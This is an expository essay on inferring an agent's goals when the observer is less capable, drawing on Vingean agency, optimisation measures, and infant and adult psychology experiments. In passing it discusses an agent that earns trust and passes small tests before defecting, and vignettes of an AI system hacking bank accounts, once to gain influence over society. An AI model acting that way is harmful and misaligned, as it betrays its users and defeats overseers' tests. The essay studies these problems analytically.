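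Vingean agency is agency as it appears to an observer who plans worse than the agent. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting agents smarter than oneself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He need not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as the best plan he can think of. He can work out what would be good or bad for her goal and expect things to go well for it, but he can't work out what she will do.

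One can state the condition more exactly. Let U be the goal and x any action. Bob sees Alice as this kind of agent with respect to U if, for every action a that he thinks she might take,

a maximises E[U(x) | Alice chose a] over all actions x

where E is Bob's own expectation. In other words, if he wanted U himself and learned what she had chosen, he would choose the same. A car owner with no idea what is wrong with the engine has this attitude to a good mechanic. When the mechanic reaches for the fuel pump, the owner decides that the pump is probably faulty.

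If Bob thinks Alice is never wrong where he is right, he does not need to model her beliefs separately from the facts. When Alice is looking for cheese and turns left, he may as well conclude that there is cheese on the left, not just that she believes there is. His best estimate of her beliefs is always, on average, the same as his best estimate of the facts. Dennett's intentional stance needs both beliefs and desires, but Bob can nearly always explain Alice's actions with desires alone.

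An observer who plans worse than the agent can't always predict its actions, even when he knows what it believes. If Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity, he can know that she believes time is relative, and even accept the sentence as true, without knowing how to use it. He goes on predicting events with Newton's laws. When she starts covering a whiteboard with symbols that he can't even divide into equations, he can only guess what she will write next from what she has written before. But Alice's superior intelligence doesn't give her evidence she has never seen. If Bob has hidden her keys in a drawer, he knows something about where she will look that he couldn't infer from his own beliefs about where the keys are.

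Vingean agency also disappears if Bob learns enough about Alice, or becomes good enough at calculating, to predict each of her actions, because he then no longer needs her goal to predict anything. In intermediate cases, Alice and Bob each know some things that the other doesn't. Someone who understands how ants follow trails can explain their arrival in the kitchen step by step, but will usually think of them as finding the food because that is easier.

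Any abstraction is dispensable to someone who can calculate what goes on underneath it. One can predict that a helium balloon will rise from the densities of the gases or, with far more work, by adding up the impacts of all the molecules on its skin, and the second method casts no doubt on density. The same seems true of agency when the aim is practical prediction. The difficulty is for theory, because the usual mathematics of agency assumes an observer who can already predict everything. The classical theorems that derive an agent's probabilities and preferences from its choices take all of its choices as given, including those it will never face. McGregor and colleagues also assume that the theorist knows the system's complete policy, and they prove that every system then has some description in terms of goals and beliefs, although it may be a trivial one. A theory built on this assumption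 doesn't cover a weak chess player who knows almost none of Kasparov's choices but has excellent reason to think that Kasparov wants to win.

Vanessa Kosoy proposes a measure of agency that could take the observer's computing power into account. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she scores a policy by looking for the goal and prior beliefs that best explain it. An interpretation's score rises with how well the policy serves the supposed goal and falls with the length of the program needed to state that goal and those beliefs. A goal of the form "do exactly what this policy does" is about as long to state as the policy itself, so the penalty cancels the gain. This is her answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, whose degenerate pairs relied on such goals. She also intends to replace the measure of length with one suited to limited computing power. The result would then depend on how much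 the observer can compute, so the same system could be an agent to an observer with little computing power and a predictable mechanism to one with plenty.

It is less clear whether the measure would reveal the agent's goal. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's prior beliefs are known, any two goals that fit its behaviour must be nearly equivalent in a precise sense. She has since marked that version of the conjecture as false, but left open whether another holds. She also expects inference to be accurate only as the agent's score grows without limit, which doesn't help with agents whose scores are high but finite.

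### When an apparent mistake is the observer's

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* recasts Bob's attitude as a property of an agent relative to an observer. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. Such an agent may still fail, and it may fall well short of what is possible.

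The standard illustration is an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. One person claims that it would follow plan X, and another thinks of a plan Y that seems to make more. If the system is efficient relative to these people, it will follow X only if they have overlooked a flaw in Y or a merit in X, so an apparent mistake by the system is evidence that the observers have misjudged the plans.

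A modern chess program has this property relative to most people at chess. When it makes a baffling move, an ordinary player should conclude that it is about to do very well or that the move he expected was worse than he thought, not that it has a goal other than winning. But nobody doubts that the program is playing to win, and in Arbital's argument the observer likewise knows the goal and only revises his opinion of the plans. An observer who is trying to infer the goal has another possible explanation, which is that the action was the best plan for a different goal. He may be unable to tell a brilliant plan for the goal he expected from an ordinary plan for another one.

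Few real agents are efficient in any wide sense. Perfect players of noughts and crosses exist, but according to Arbital, even chess programs far stronger than any human are not efficient relative to all of humanity, since a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move. That assessment dates from the 2010s and may no longer hold for chess. Companies are far from efficient. A firm's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, after many investors have seen for years that keeping him was a mistake.

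A critic who replied to the article went further and questioned whether efficiency matters much. People who worry about advanced AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the critic saw no important change in the safety problem when systems become smarter in every way. The critic argued that being better at everything is enough to produce many of the effects that interest people, but that hardly any of those effects require it. The author replied that one should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, and that it is a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable system will do something obviously stupid. He conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* assumes a system that is superhuman at every important task, to keep its argument simple, and acknowledges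 that this is "not an innocuous assumption".

Assuming that an agent is efficient is risky for goal inference. If the agent is not efficient, an observer who makes this assumption can never recognise its mistakes. She has to explain each blunder either as a good move she doesn't understand or as a sign that the agent wanted something else. A grandmaster could conclude in this way that a beginner cares more about pawns than about winning. Arbital's restriction of efficiency to a domain matters here, because seeing a system play chess brilliantly doesn't justify assuming that it books train tickets equally well.

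### Optimisation power in bits

If the observer is to judge an agent by its results, it would help to know how impressive the results are. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, offers a measure. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Let p be the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then

optimisation power = log₂(1/p) bits

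An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, and one in the best 1/1024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, p is the probability of doing at least this well when nobody is steering.

The measure requires the agent's ranking of outcomes, which an observer inferring its goal does not have. Yudkowsky raises this difficulty himself. If a coin is tossed 30 times, any particular sequence of heads and tails has a chance of about one in a billion, so if a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. An observer who may choose the goal after seeing the outcome can therefore attribute enormous optimisation power to anything.

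His remedy is to suppose that a mind is at work only if doing so predicts or compresses the observations by more than the complexity it adds. That complexity includes specifying what the mind wants and how powerful it is. Specifying the string of tosses as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so there is no net saving. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" does compress the observations, but "it always lands heads" compresses them just as much without mentioning wanting. Supposing a goal is useful when the observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps towards it, as Bob can with Alice.

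Even with a known ranking, a high score is evidence of an optimiser only if the outcome is more likely with one than without one, as one reader of Yudkowsky's post observed. If any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The same reasoning applies to goals. If a champion finishes a game slightly ahead on material but without a win, the observer should wonder whether he wanted to win, because a player of his strength who wanted to would be expected to do better.

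The choice of baseline also causes problems. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though both are equally easy to press. Getting a taco is also much harder in a desert than in a Californian city, but the score reflects this only if the baseline already includes the difference. And an observer who knew everything would be surprised by nothing, so nothing would seem to count as an optimiser for her. The reply was that the baseline p describes how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, so her current expectations don't matter. But to set aside what she knows about the agent while keeping what she knows about the rest of the world, she must already know where in the world the agent is.

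The observer's own ability also affects the baseline. Yudkowsky remarks that people give little credit to a solution that is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it hard. An observer who immediately sees the best route assumes anyone would take it, so she notices only failures to take it.

### A shortcut that only the agent knows

A numerical example shows how the difference in ability changes the inferred goal. The man from the yard has reached a fork, where he can stay on the main street or turn down a lane. The woman thinks he is equally likely to be going to the station or the library. By her map, the station is 10 minutes away by the main street and 12 by the lane, and the library is 8 minutes away by the main street and 4 by the lane. He takes the lane.

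In fact he wants the station. He knows a passage through a courtyard that makes the trip by the lane 6 minutes, so he has chosen perfectly. The woman doesn't know about the passage. With β at 1, she calculates that a man would take the lane 12% of the time if he wanted the station and 98% of the time if he wanted the library. Her probability for the library therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

Suppose she hears that he is an exceptionally sensible man and raises β to 2. Her probability for the library rises to 98%. What she heard was true, but the higher β increases the effect of the mistake in her map, so she becomes surer of the wrong goal. If she had known about the courtyard, she would have seen that the lane saved him 4 minutes whichever place he wanted, and she would have stayed at 50% for any value of β.

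She can protect herself by allowing that her map may be incomplete. She can assign some probability to a shortcut to the station that starts in the lane and saves as much time as the courtyard does, even if she doesn't know where it runs. The table gives her probability that he is going to the library after she sees him take the lane.

| β | She is sure there is no shortcut | She allows a 10% chance of one | She allows a 50% chance of one | She knows the shortcut |
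|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 83% | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

In the first column of results, her probability for the wrong destination approaches 1 as β rises, but in the next two it levels off. If she gives the shortcut probability p, a man who wants the station is at least p times as likely to take the lane as one who wants the library, so her probability for the library cannot exceed 1/(1 + p). With p at 50%, the ceiling is two thirds. Even a 10% doubt about her map keeps her probability below 91%, however large β is.

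Her doubt also weakens her guess when the guess is right. If there were no courtyard and he wanted the library, she would see the same walk, and her confidence in the library would still drop from 89% to 64%. Watching him for longer would not make up the difference. After he has taken the lane on three mornings, an observer who is sure of her map puts the library at 99.8%, while one who allows an even chance of a shortcut has reached only 67%, which is the ceiling. The shortcut either exists on all three mornings or on none, so the second and third walks add almost nothing to the first. If she instead gave the shortcut a new, independent even chance of existing each morning, she would reach 85% after three walks. After enough mornings she would be as sure of the library as if she had never doubted the map, even if he were going somewhere else.

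She learns about the town instead. If somebody tells her that the man is going to the station, his turn into the lane raises her probability for a shortcut from 50% to 89%. She now expects the lane to take about 6.6 minutes, compared with 10 by the main street, so she would follow him if she wanted to reach the station herself. She is treating him as Bob treats Alice, using his apparent mistake to correct her map. But she can do this only because she knows where he is going. Otherwise, she has to learn about both the town and the man from the same step, and she can't be sure how to divide the evidence between them.

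The best source for the 50% would be a record of earlier occasions when his route looked odd and she later found out how long he took. If he usually arrived sooner than he could have by any route on her map, she should expect hidden shortcuts. Her estimate, like Bob's confidence in Alice, would rest on past outcomes.

### A shortcut that only the observer knows

In the reverse case, the woman knows about the courtyard and the man does not. He wants to reach the station and goes straight down the main street, the best route he knows. The main street also has a bakery, which is 3 minutes from the fork by that street and 9 by the lane. She considers the station and the bakery equally likely destinations.

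With β at 1, she calculates that a man who wanted the station would go straight on only 2% of the time, because the lane would save him 4 minutes. A man who wanted the bakery would almost certainly go straight on, so she gives the bakery a probability of 98%. Here, too, more trust makes her inference worse, and with β at 2 she gives the bakery 99.97%.

In this case she reasons from instrumental efficiency. She concludes that he can't be going to the station by the main street, because the lane would get him there sooner. Her argument looks correct, but it would be sound only if he never missed a route that she can see, and he can miss one. Her error here is to assume that he has the same map as she does, whereas earlier it was to treat her own map as complete.

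The second error is easier to repair, because she knows exactly what he may not know. If she learns that he has never heard of the courtyard, she can work out his choice on a map without it, and her probability for the bakery falls to 53%. If she thinks there is an even chance that he knows about the courtyard, her probability is 69%. She can't be certain again, because a man who wants the station and doesn't know about the courtyard takes the same walk as a man who wants the bakery, whether or not the second man knows about it.

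An observer who is willing to make either repair still has to decide which one applies. When a man whose abilities she doesn't know takes a route that looks inferior, he may know a road she doesn't, may not know one she does, or may want to go somewhere else. If he has taken surprising routes before and arrived early, he probably knows a road she doesn't, whereas if he tends to arrive late, he is more likely to be missing one she knows.

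### Letting the outcome carry the evidence

The woman allowed for one unknown shortcut, on one road to one place. A very weak observer has no reason to stop there. The main street may also have a quick way to the library, and either road may have unknown shortcuts to anywhere. As she allows for more of these, each road becomes about as probable under one goal as under another, so she learns less from his choice between them. At the limit, any action may serve any goal, and she learns nothing from watching him. She therefore risks a confident mistake if she trusts her own map, but can't draw any conclusion from his actions if she distrusts it completely.

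She can still see where he ends up. Suppose she expects him to reach whichever of the two places he wants 95% of the time, and to end up at the other by mistake the rest of the time. If she initially thinks the two goals equally likely and then sees him walk into the station, she can be 95% confident that he wanted to go there. She needs an estimate of his competence to infer this, but no map. If she expected him to reach his goal only 60% of the time, the same arrival would make her 60% confident.

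This works less well if she has already drawn strong conclusions from his route. With β at 1 and full confidence in her map, she gave the library 89% when he turned into the lane, and she gives the station only 70% after he arrives there. With β at 2, she gave the library 98%, and after watching him walk into the station she still thinks it 75% likely that he was looking for the library and got lost. The observer who allowed an even chance of a shortcut, with β at 1, ends at 91% for the station.

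Some predictable outcomes are not evidence of a goal. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a ball in a pinball machine takes an unpredictable path and reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom, yet nobody calls gravity intelligent. In a later discussion of the same essay, another reader made the point with a coin, whose single tosses are unpredictable although a long run comes out close to half heads. The coin is the easier case because nearly all long sequences of tosses are close to half heads, so the result scores almost no bits and needs no explanation. The pinball does reach a small target, but one can explain this by following the ball from bumper to bumper, without referring to a destination. If the hole is raised or blocked, the ball settles somewhere else, whereas a friend driving to the airport who finds a road closed takes another route there.

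Interference of this kind is the observer's best test, because she can carry it out without understanding any of the agent's moves. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared his examples to a room thermostat. An observer can predict the room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Even if the thermostat were in a sealed box, she could infer that something was controlling the temperature, because it stayed the same while the actions varied. For the woman at the fork, a single arrival at the station is some evidence that the man wanted to go there. Arrivals from different parts of town, on days when different streets are closed, would be hard to explain any other way.

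The observer also has to be able to tell what the outcome is. Some outcomes are easy to recognise, such as someone walking into a station or, for anyone who knows the rules, checkmate. Others are as hard to interpret as the actions that led to them. Yudkowsky's essay *Recognizing Intelligence* imagines explorers on another planet who find a large metal object full of superconducting wires and hundreds of closely matched gears, and asks whether they could infer that some optimisation process had made it. One reader replied that nobody can tell just by looking, because judging what simple processes there could produce requires wide knowledge of the surroundings. Even if the explorers did conclude that someone had designed the object, they still would not know what for. Similarly, a patient who receives a new drug, or a company that receives a thousand-page contract, may be unable to tell whose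 interests it serves until they have lived with it for some time.

An observer who waits for the outcome to learn an agent's goal may learn it too late. A chess player who can't follow Kasparov's moves learns what they were for when he is mated, and he loses only a game. But if someone entrusts her savings to an adviser whose goal is to disappear with them, she gets conclusive evidence only once the money is gone. An observer can learn from outcomes only if there are several of them, or at least if the first bad one is survivable.

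Earlier results, such as his record over the first year, would not help her infer his intentions, because an honest adviser and a patient swindler would both spend that year answering letters promptly, producing decent returns and earning her trust so that she leaves more money with them. If 95% of each kind would produce a good first year, seeing one does not change her probability that he is honest. Money, information and other people's trust are useful for many purposes, so acquiring them shows that an agent is capable but not what it will use them for. Greater ability can make this worse, because an agent that plans further ahead has more of its plan to complete before different goals lead to different results.

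A long run of successful predictions doesn't establish the agent's goal either. In the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that treating a system as pursuing a goal may predict its behaviour in every situation seen so far without explaining why the prediction should hold in a very different one. jbkjr agreed that extending the description to new circumstances requires further assumptions about how the system is built and how it learns. The client's theory that her adviser wants to serve her has predicted his conduct perfectly for a year, but during that year he never controlled enough money to be worth stealing.

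She could try to find out sooner whether he is honest by setting up a small test in which an honest man and a thief would behave differently, such as leaving him in sole charge of a modest sum. This will catch a thief who thinks only about that sum. A thief who thinks further ahead than she does will return all of it, because her trust is worth more to him than the money.

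## Experiments on people as observers

So far, the woman at the window has used Bayes' rule to weigh the man's possible goals. Psychologists have tested whether real people do anything similar, usually by showing them cartoons in which a simple shape moves among obstacles. Some of the earliest experiments were on infants. Because infants can't say what goal they think a shape has, the experimenters timed how long they looked at the cartoons.

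### Infants and the jumping circle

Infants who see the same event repeatedly look at it for less time on each showing, which psychologists call habituation. They usually look longer again when the event changes. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* (2022) explains that they also look longer at events they find unexpected or hard to process. Experimenters can therefore use looking time to find out what infants were expecting.

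Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) applied this method to goals in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews the literature, describes their animation. A small circle moves towards a large one, stops at a rectangle between them and goes back. It then sets off again, jumps over the rectangle and touches the large circle. Once the infants had habituated to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small circle now either went straight to the large one or jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. The infants looked longer at the jump.

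The infants had already seen the jump many times, so if only novelty mattered, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had identified the small circle's goal and expected it to take the most sensible route in the new situation. A control group saw the same jumps with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants later looked about equally long at the jump and the straight path, so a preference for watching jumps doesn't by itself explain the main result. Gergely and colleagues think the control infants had stopped making predictions about a circle that jumped for no reason. But, as Wik points out, the sample was small and could easily have missed a real difference.

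The title of the 1995 paper claims more than the looking times can support, since an infant can expect the circle to take a path without attributing an intention to it. Two of its authors accepted this criticism and developed the teleological stance, which doesn't require attributing beliefs or desires. In their next experiment, they removed the signs that the small circle was alive, so it flew in over the rectangle as if it might have been thrown. Nine- and twelve-month-olds still looked longer at the curved path after the rectangle had gone. As a control, other infants first saw the same flight over a rectangle with enough room underneath for the circle to pass, which served the same purpose as the gap in the wall of the yard. These infants formed no particular expectation.

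Skerry and Spelke (2014) report an argument by Paulus and others that infants could have expectations about the path of an action without representing the action as directed at a goal. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe the more specific possibility that infants begin with assumptions about how purposeful movement looks, for example that the agent moves along a flat surface facing its goal. An infant with this assumption would find it odd for an agent to jump when there is no obstacle, even without comparing the effort of two routes.

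In Liu and Spelke's experiment, as Wik describes it, six-month-olds first watched an agent make high jumps with nothing in its way. A low barrier then appeared, and the agent cleared it with either the same high jump or a lower one. The infants looked longer at the high jump. A preference for flat paths cannot explain this, because both movements were jumps. When there was no barrier in the final scene, the infants showed no preference, so high jumps are not simply more interesting to watch. Infants who had only noticed that things usually pass close above obstacles might behave in the same way, but that explanation is much less natural than a preference for flat paths. It is also curious that the infants expected the agent to jump efficiently once there was a barrier, since they had only seen it waste effort.

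Experiments on three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for objects, bear on whether an observer must be able to perform an action to understand its goal. Liu (2019) found that these infants showed no strong preference between efficient and inefficient reaches when a person picked up an object and moved it. But when the person's touch changed the object's state, they looked longer at an inefficient reach, unless a small gap in space and time separated the touch from the change. In an earlier experiment that Wik reviews, infants of about the same age expected efficient reaching only if they had first worn Velcro gloves that let them lift a ball. Wik calls the effect at three months weak and inconsistent. Practice seems to help infants understand an action, but they don't seem to need it for actions as simple as these.

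Wik also pooled 15 papers covering 1,020 infants aged three to fifteen months. In the 36 conditions where the agent had first acted efficiently, the infants looked longer at the inefficient movement by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small effect. In the 17 control conditions, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers left null results unpublished. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.43, although differences between the experiments could produce the same pattern.

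Replications have had mixed results. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) reports four pairs of experiments, with one of each pair run in person and the other over video calls. One pair tested whether infants expect efficient action. Across the four pairs, the two settings gave comparable results. This makes it less likely that the laboratory setting produced the effect, but it isn't an independent repeat of the 1995 experiment. In several eye-tracking experiments, which record where infants look before a movement is complete, twelve-month-olds wrongly expected an agent to repeat its old path rather than go to its old goal. Ten-month-olds have also failed to expect an agent to choose whichever of two equally good items was easier to reach. There is therefore fairly good evidence that infants expect efficient routes, but weaker evidence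 that they use this expectation to predict where an agent will go.

### Adults and the aliens in the maze

Adults can state how likely they think each goal is, so an experimenter can compare their judgments with the output of a formula. In an experiment published in 2009, Baker and colleagues told 16 people from the participant pool at MIT that they would see members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a different goal. The alien was a small circle in a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. It left a trail so that participants didn't have to remember its path. Each clip stopped before the alien reached its goal, and the participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. Across 99 clips, the experimenters varied the path, the position of C, the stopping point and whether the maze's wall had a gap.

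They then compared the average ratings with the output of four models. The simplest inverse planner assumes that the alien has one fixed goal, so it treats every detour as noise. The second allows the goal to change on the way, and the third allows one stop before the final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that ignores the rest of the path and assumes the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards.

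A second experiment, with 16 new participants and 95 clips, showed the longer path first and then asked which goal the alien had at an earlier point. A third, with 23 participants, showed an alien making up to four trips to the same place and asked which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

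| Model | Where is it going? | Where was it going earlier? | Which way will it go next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best inverse planner in the first experiment. Most clips could not distinguish between the two, because an alien that takes a direct path to its goal also moves towards it at every step. In the informative clips, the alien went round a wall that had a gap and then took a few steps that suited A and B equally. The rule of thumb rates A and B the same at that point, but people rated A nearly twice as likely, since an alien that wanted B could have gone through the gap. Like an inverse planner, they were still taking account of a route that the alien had declined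 several steps before.

When the alien then turned sharply towards B, people immediately judged B to be its goal. The model that assumed a single fixed goal still gave A the higher probability because of the earlier evidence. People evidently prefer to think that an agent has changed its mind than that it was very inefficient all along.

In the second experiment, people drew weaker conclusions from the alien's movements. The best-fitting value of β for the changing-goal model dropped from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task may have been harder, and that the instructions may also have had an effect, because this time participants were told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. If the instructions were responsible, people adjust their trust in an agent's efficiency according to what they hear about the agent, as the woman did when she learned that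 the man was exceptionally sensible.

The third experiment tested how readily people infer that an agent intends to stop somewhere on the way to its destination. They seldom inferred a stop when the alien's path curved around a wall or wobbled slightly in different places. They did infer one when the alien repeatedly went out of its way to the same spot, and they grew more confident with each trip from a different starting point. Longer detours persuaded them more than short ones. People therefore seem to treat stops much as Baker and colleagues' prior does, favouring a more complicated goal only when its better fit to the path outweighs its added complexity.

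No single model best matched people's judgments in all three experiments. The changing-goal model was best when people judged a goal from one path, and the model with a stop was best when they predicted a new trip. In the third experiment, the changing-goal model predicted erratic movement because it assumed that the alien's goal would keep changing. Baker and colleagues conclude that people use different ideas of a goal in different tasks. That is plausible, but it means that the efficient-action assumption can't predict people's judgments until somebody specifies what kinds of goal those people have in mind. The experimenters learned this partly from the judgments themselves.

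The mazes also removed any difference in ability between the agent and the observer. Participants saw the whole layout, knew that the aliens could pass through gaps but not walls, and could find the shortest route at a glance. In the first two experiments they had a complete list of goals. The results are strong evidence that people apply the efficient-action assumption when they can easily work out the efficient action, but the experiments didn't test what people do when a problem is too hard for them.

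### Allowing for habits and mistakes

Most people waste some effort when they move. A man who walks with a swagger takes more steps than he needs, but the extra steps don't each have a purpose. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, proposed that people judge an agent's efficiency against how that agent usually moves. In one experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when interpreting its actions. In another, participants explained an agent's movements in their own words. Whether they gave an unnecessary movement a purpose depended on how inefficient it was compared with how that agent usually moved, not on how inefficient the path was in itself.

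This gives an observer some protection against mistaking a habit for a goal, but it also has a drawback, which Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger's two experiments do not resolve. Suppose the man in the yard has taken a detour past the bench every day for a year. An observer who discounts the detour as a habit will no longer consider that he might like sitting there. She can tell a habit from a goal only if she has seen him in situations where the two would lead him to act differently.

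Mistakes are harder to discount than habits because an agent may not repeat them. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people allow for three kinds of mistake: pursuing a garbled version of one's goal, failing to plan ahead, and carrying out a plan clumsily. Their first task used a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. They recruited 20 people online, excluded two, and showed the rest 16 clips, paying them according to how much probability they gave to the true goal.

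In one clip, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the others it will need, and gets stuck at the second. The participants decided that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. The standard Boltzmann model instead gave the red gem a lower probability at that moment and the yellow gem a higher one, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. The model computes the consequences of every action in advance and treats the agent as having done the same, so it cannot account for a failure of foresight. Across all the clips, a model that allowed for limited planning and occasional slips had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments.

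In the second task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 32 people and kept 27. In one clip, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks the letters as "paer". People settled on "pear" once all four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because the agent could reach it from "paer" in fewer moves. The full model, which added garbled goals to the other two kinds of mistake, had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgments.

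Simpler models did slightly better on some sets of clips. In the gem maze, models with slips but no planning failures matched people's inferences a little more closely when slips were the only mistakes. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, and such a short detour looks much like noise. The richer model's advantage was greatest where one early oversight affected many later steps, as in the earlier example of the unnoticed gap, where the Boltzmann formula failed.

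After each of the last two clips, the experimenters asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. No participant reported a mistake when there was none. Participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem maze and 70% in the block task, but identified clumsy actions correctly only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues infer that people can work out the agent's goal without consciously recognising its mistake.

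These results are encouraging for an observer who sees more than the agent does, because people did not treat the agent's mistakes as preferences. However, the experimenters designed the clips around the kinds of mistake in their model, all of which are familiar from daily life, such as forgetting a key. They also excluded participants who scored too few points for guessing the goal, so the averages cover only the more successful observers. It is still unclear how well people understand the mistakes of an agent whose weaknesses are unlike their own, and Alanqary and colleagues ask which other limitations people can recognise.

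To make such allowances, an observer needs some idea of how capable the agent is. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Plans or Outcomes*, studied how people judge this. Their participants watched agents search a maze for an exit and rated how intelligent each agent was. Because the exit was hidden, an agent could search sensibly and still find it last, or search badly and find it at once. Participants used both plans and outcomes in their ratings, and could judge an agent by its plan when they did not see the outcome. How much they relied on plans or outcomes was related to their scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether a person stops to check an answer that comes easily to mind.

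Kryven and colleagues conclude that people judge an agent's ability by its plans when they have enough information and can spare the mental effort, and otherwise by its outcomes. An observer who can't follow the agent's plan always has to rely on outcomes. These are a reasonable guide to ability when there are many of them, but a single lucky result will make a poor planner look clever. If the observer then uses that impression to interpret the agent's next actions, she may look for a deep purpose behind a blunder.

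### Agents that play better than their observers

An experimenter can easily write a cartoon in which an agent overlooks a key, but it is much harder to produce an agent that plans better than the participants. Many programs that play board games now do. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. A professional would normally have played closer to the edge.

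One of the English-language commentators called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play such a move and found it beautiful. DeepMind's researchers later reported that, by the program's estimate, the chance of a human choosing it was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to regard the move as one of its finest.

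Two games later, AlphaGo's strange moves were real mistakes. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game disrupted AlphaGo's calculations, and the program went on to lose. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, it went wrong at move 79, but its estimate of its chances did not fall until about move 87. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust every strange move would have looked for brilliance in these mistakes. AlphaGo was far stronger than nearly everyone watching, but its good record was not enough to tell whether a particular move was good.

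Experts can learn to understand some of the moves that baffle them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in PNAS in 2025, Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play, and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

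Four players are too few to estimate the improvement reliably, and some of it may have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, the result suggests that the difference in ability came partly from options the grandmasters did not consider, and that examples could supply some of those options. The grandmasters were also among the strongest human players, and a club player might not have understood what the same solutions were meant to illustrate.

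The observers in these cases knew the agent's goal and misjudged only its actions. The commentators knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, and the grandmasters knew that AlphaZero's moves were meant to be good. They could therefore take an apparent mistake as a sign that they had misjudged the move, as in Arbital's argument about instrumental efficiency.

To test whether observers misjudge an agent's goal, an experimenter would have to hide that goal from them. A strong chess program could play some games to win, some to reach a draw, and some to keep its queen on the board for as long as possible. Players of different strengths could then watch the first thirty moves of each game and guess the program's goal. If the efficient-action assumption misleads weak observers as the theory predicts, beginners should make confident errors that stronger players avoid, and those who knew how strong the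 program was might be more confident without being more accurate. None of the experiments described here combined a hidden goal with an agent more capable than its observers. Those with hidden goals used agents whose best route the participants could easily see, and the experts who faced a superior player knew its goal.

### Judging an AI system that did harm

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people judge AI systems whose actions have hurt somebody. They used vignettes, which are short written stories followed by questions. In the first story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system hacks into bank accounts to do so. Fifty people from Britain and the United States rated the user and the system from 0 to 100 on several scales.

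On average, participants rated the AI system 80 as a cause of the loss and the user 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45. They also rated the system as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 to 38. When participants explained their answers, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy, and only 6% mentioned how capable the system was.

In a second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI system decided for itself, with more than 50 people reading each version. In the first version, the user told the system to hack the accounts. In the second, which repeated the original story, the user chose the goal and the system chose the method. In the third, the system chose both. It worked out that money would increase its influence over society, and hacked the accounts to get some. The table gives the average ratings, with the AI system's before the user's.

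| What the AI system decided | Cause | Blame | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
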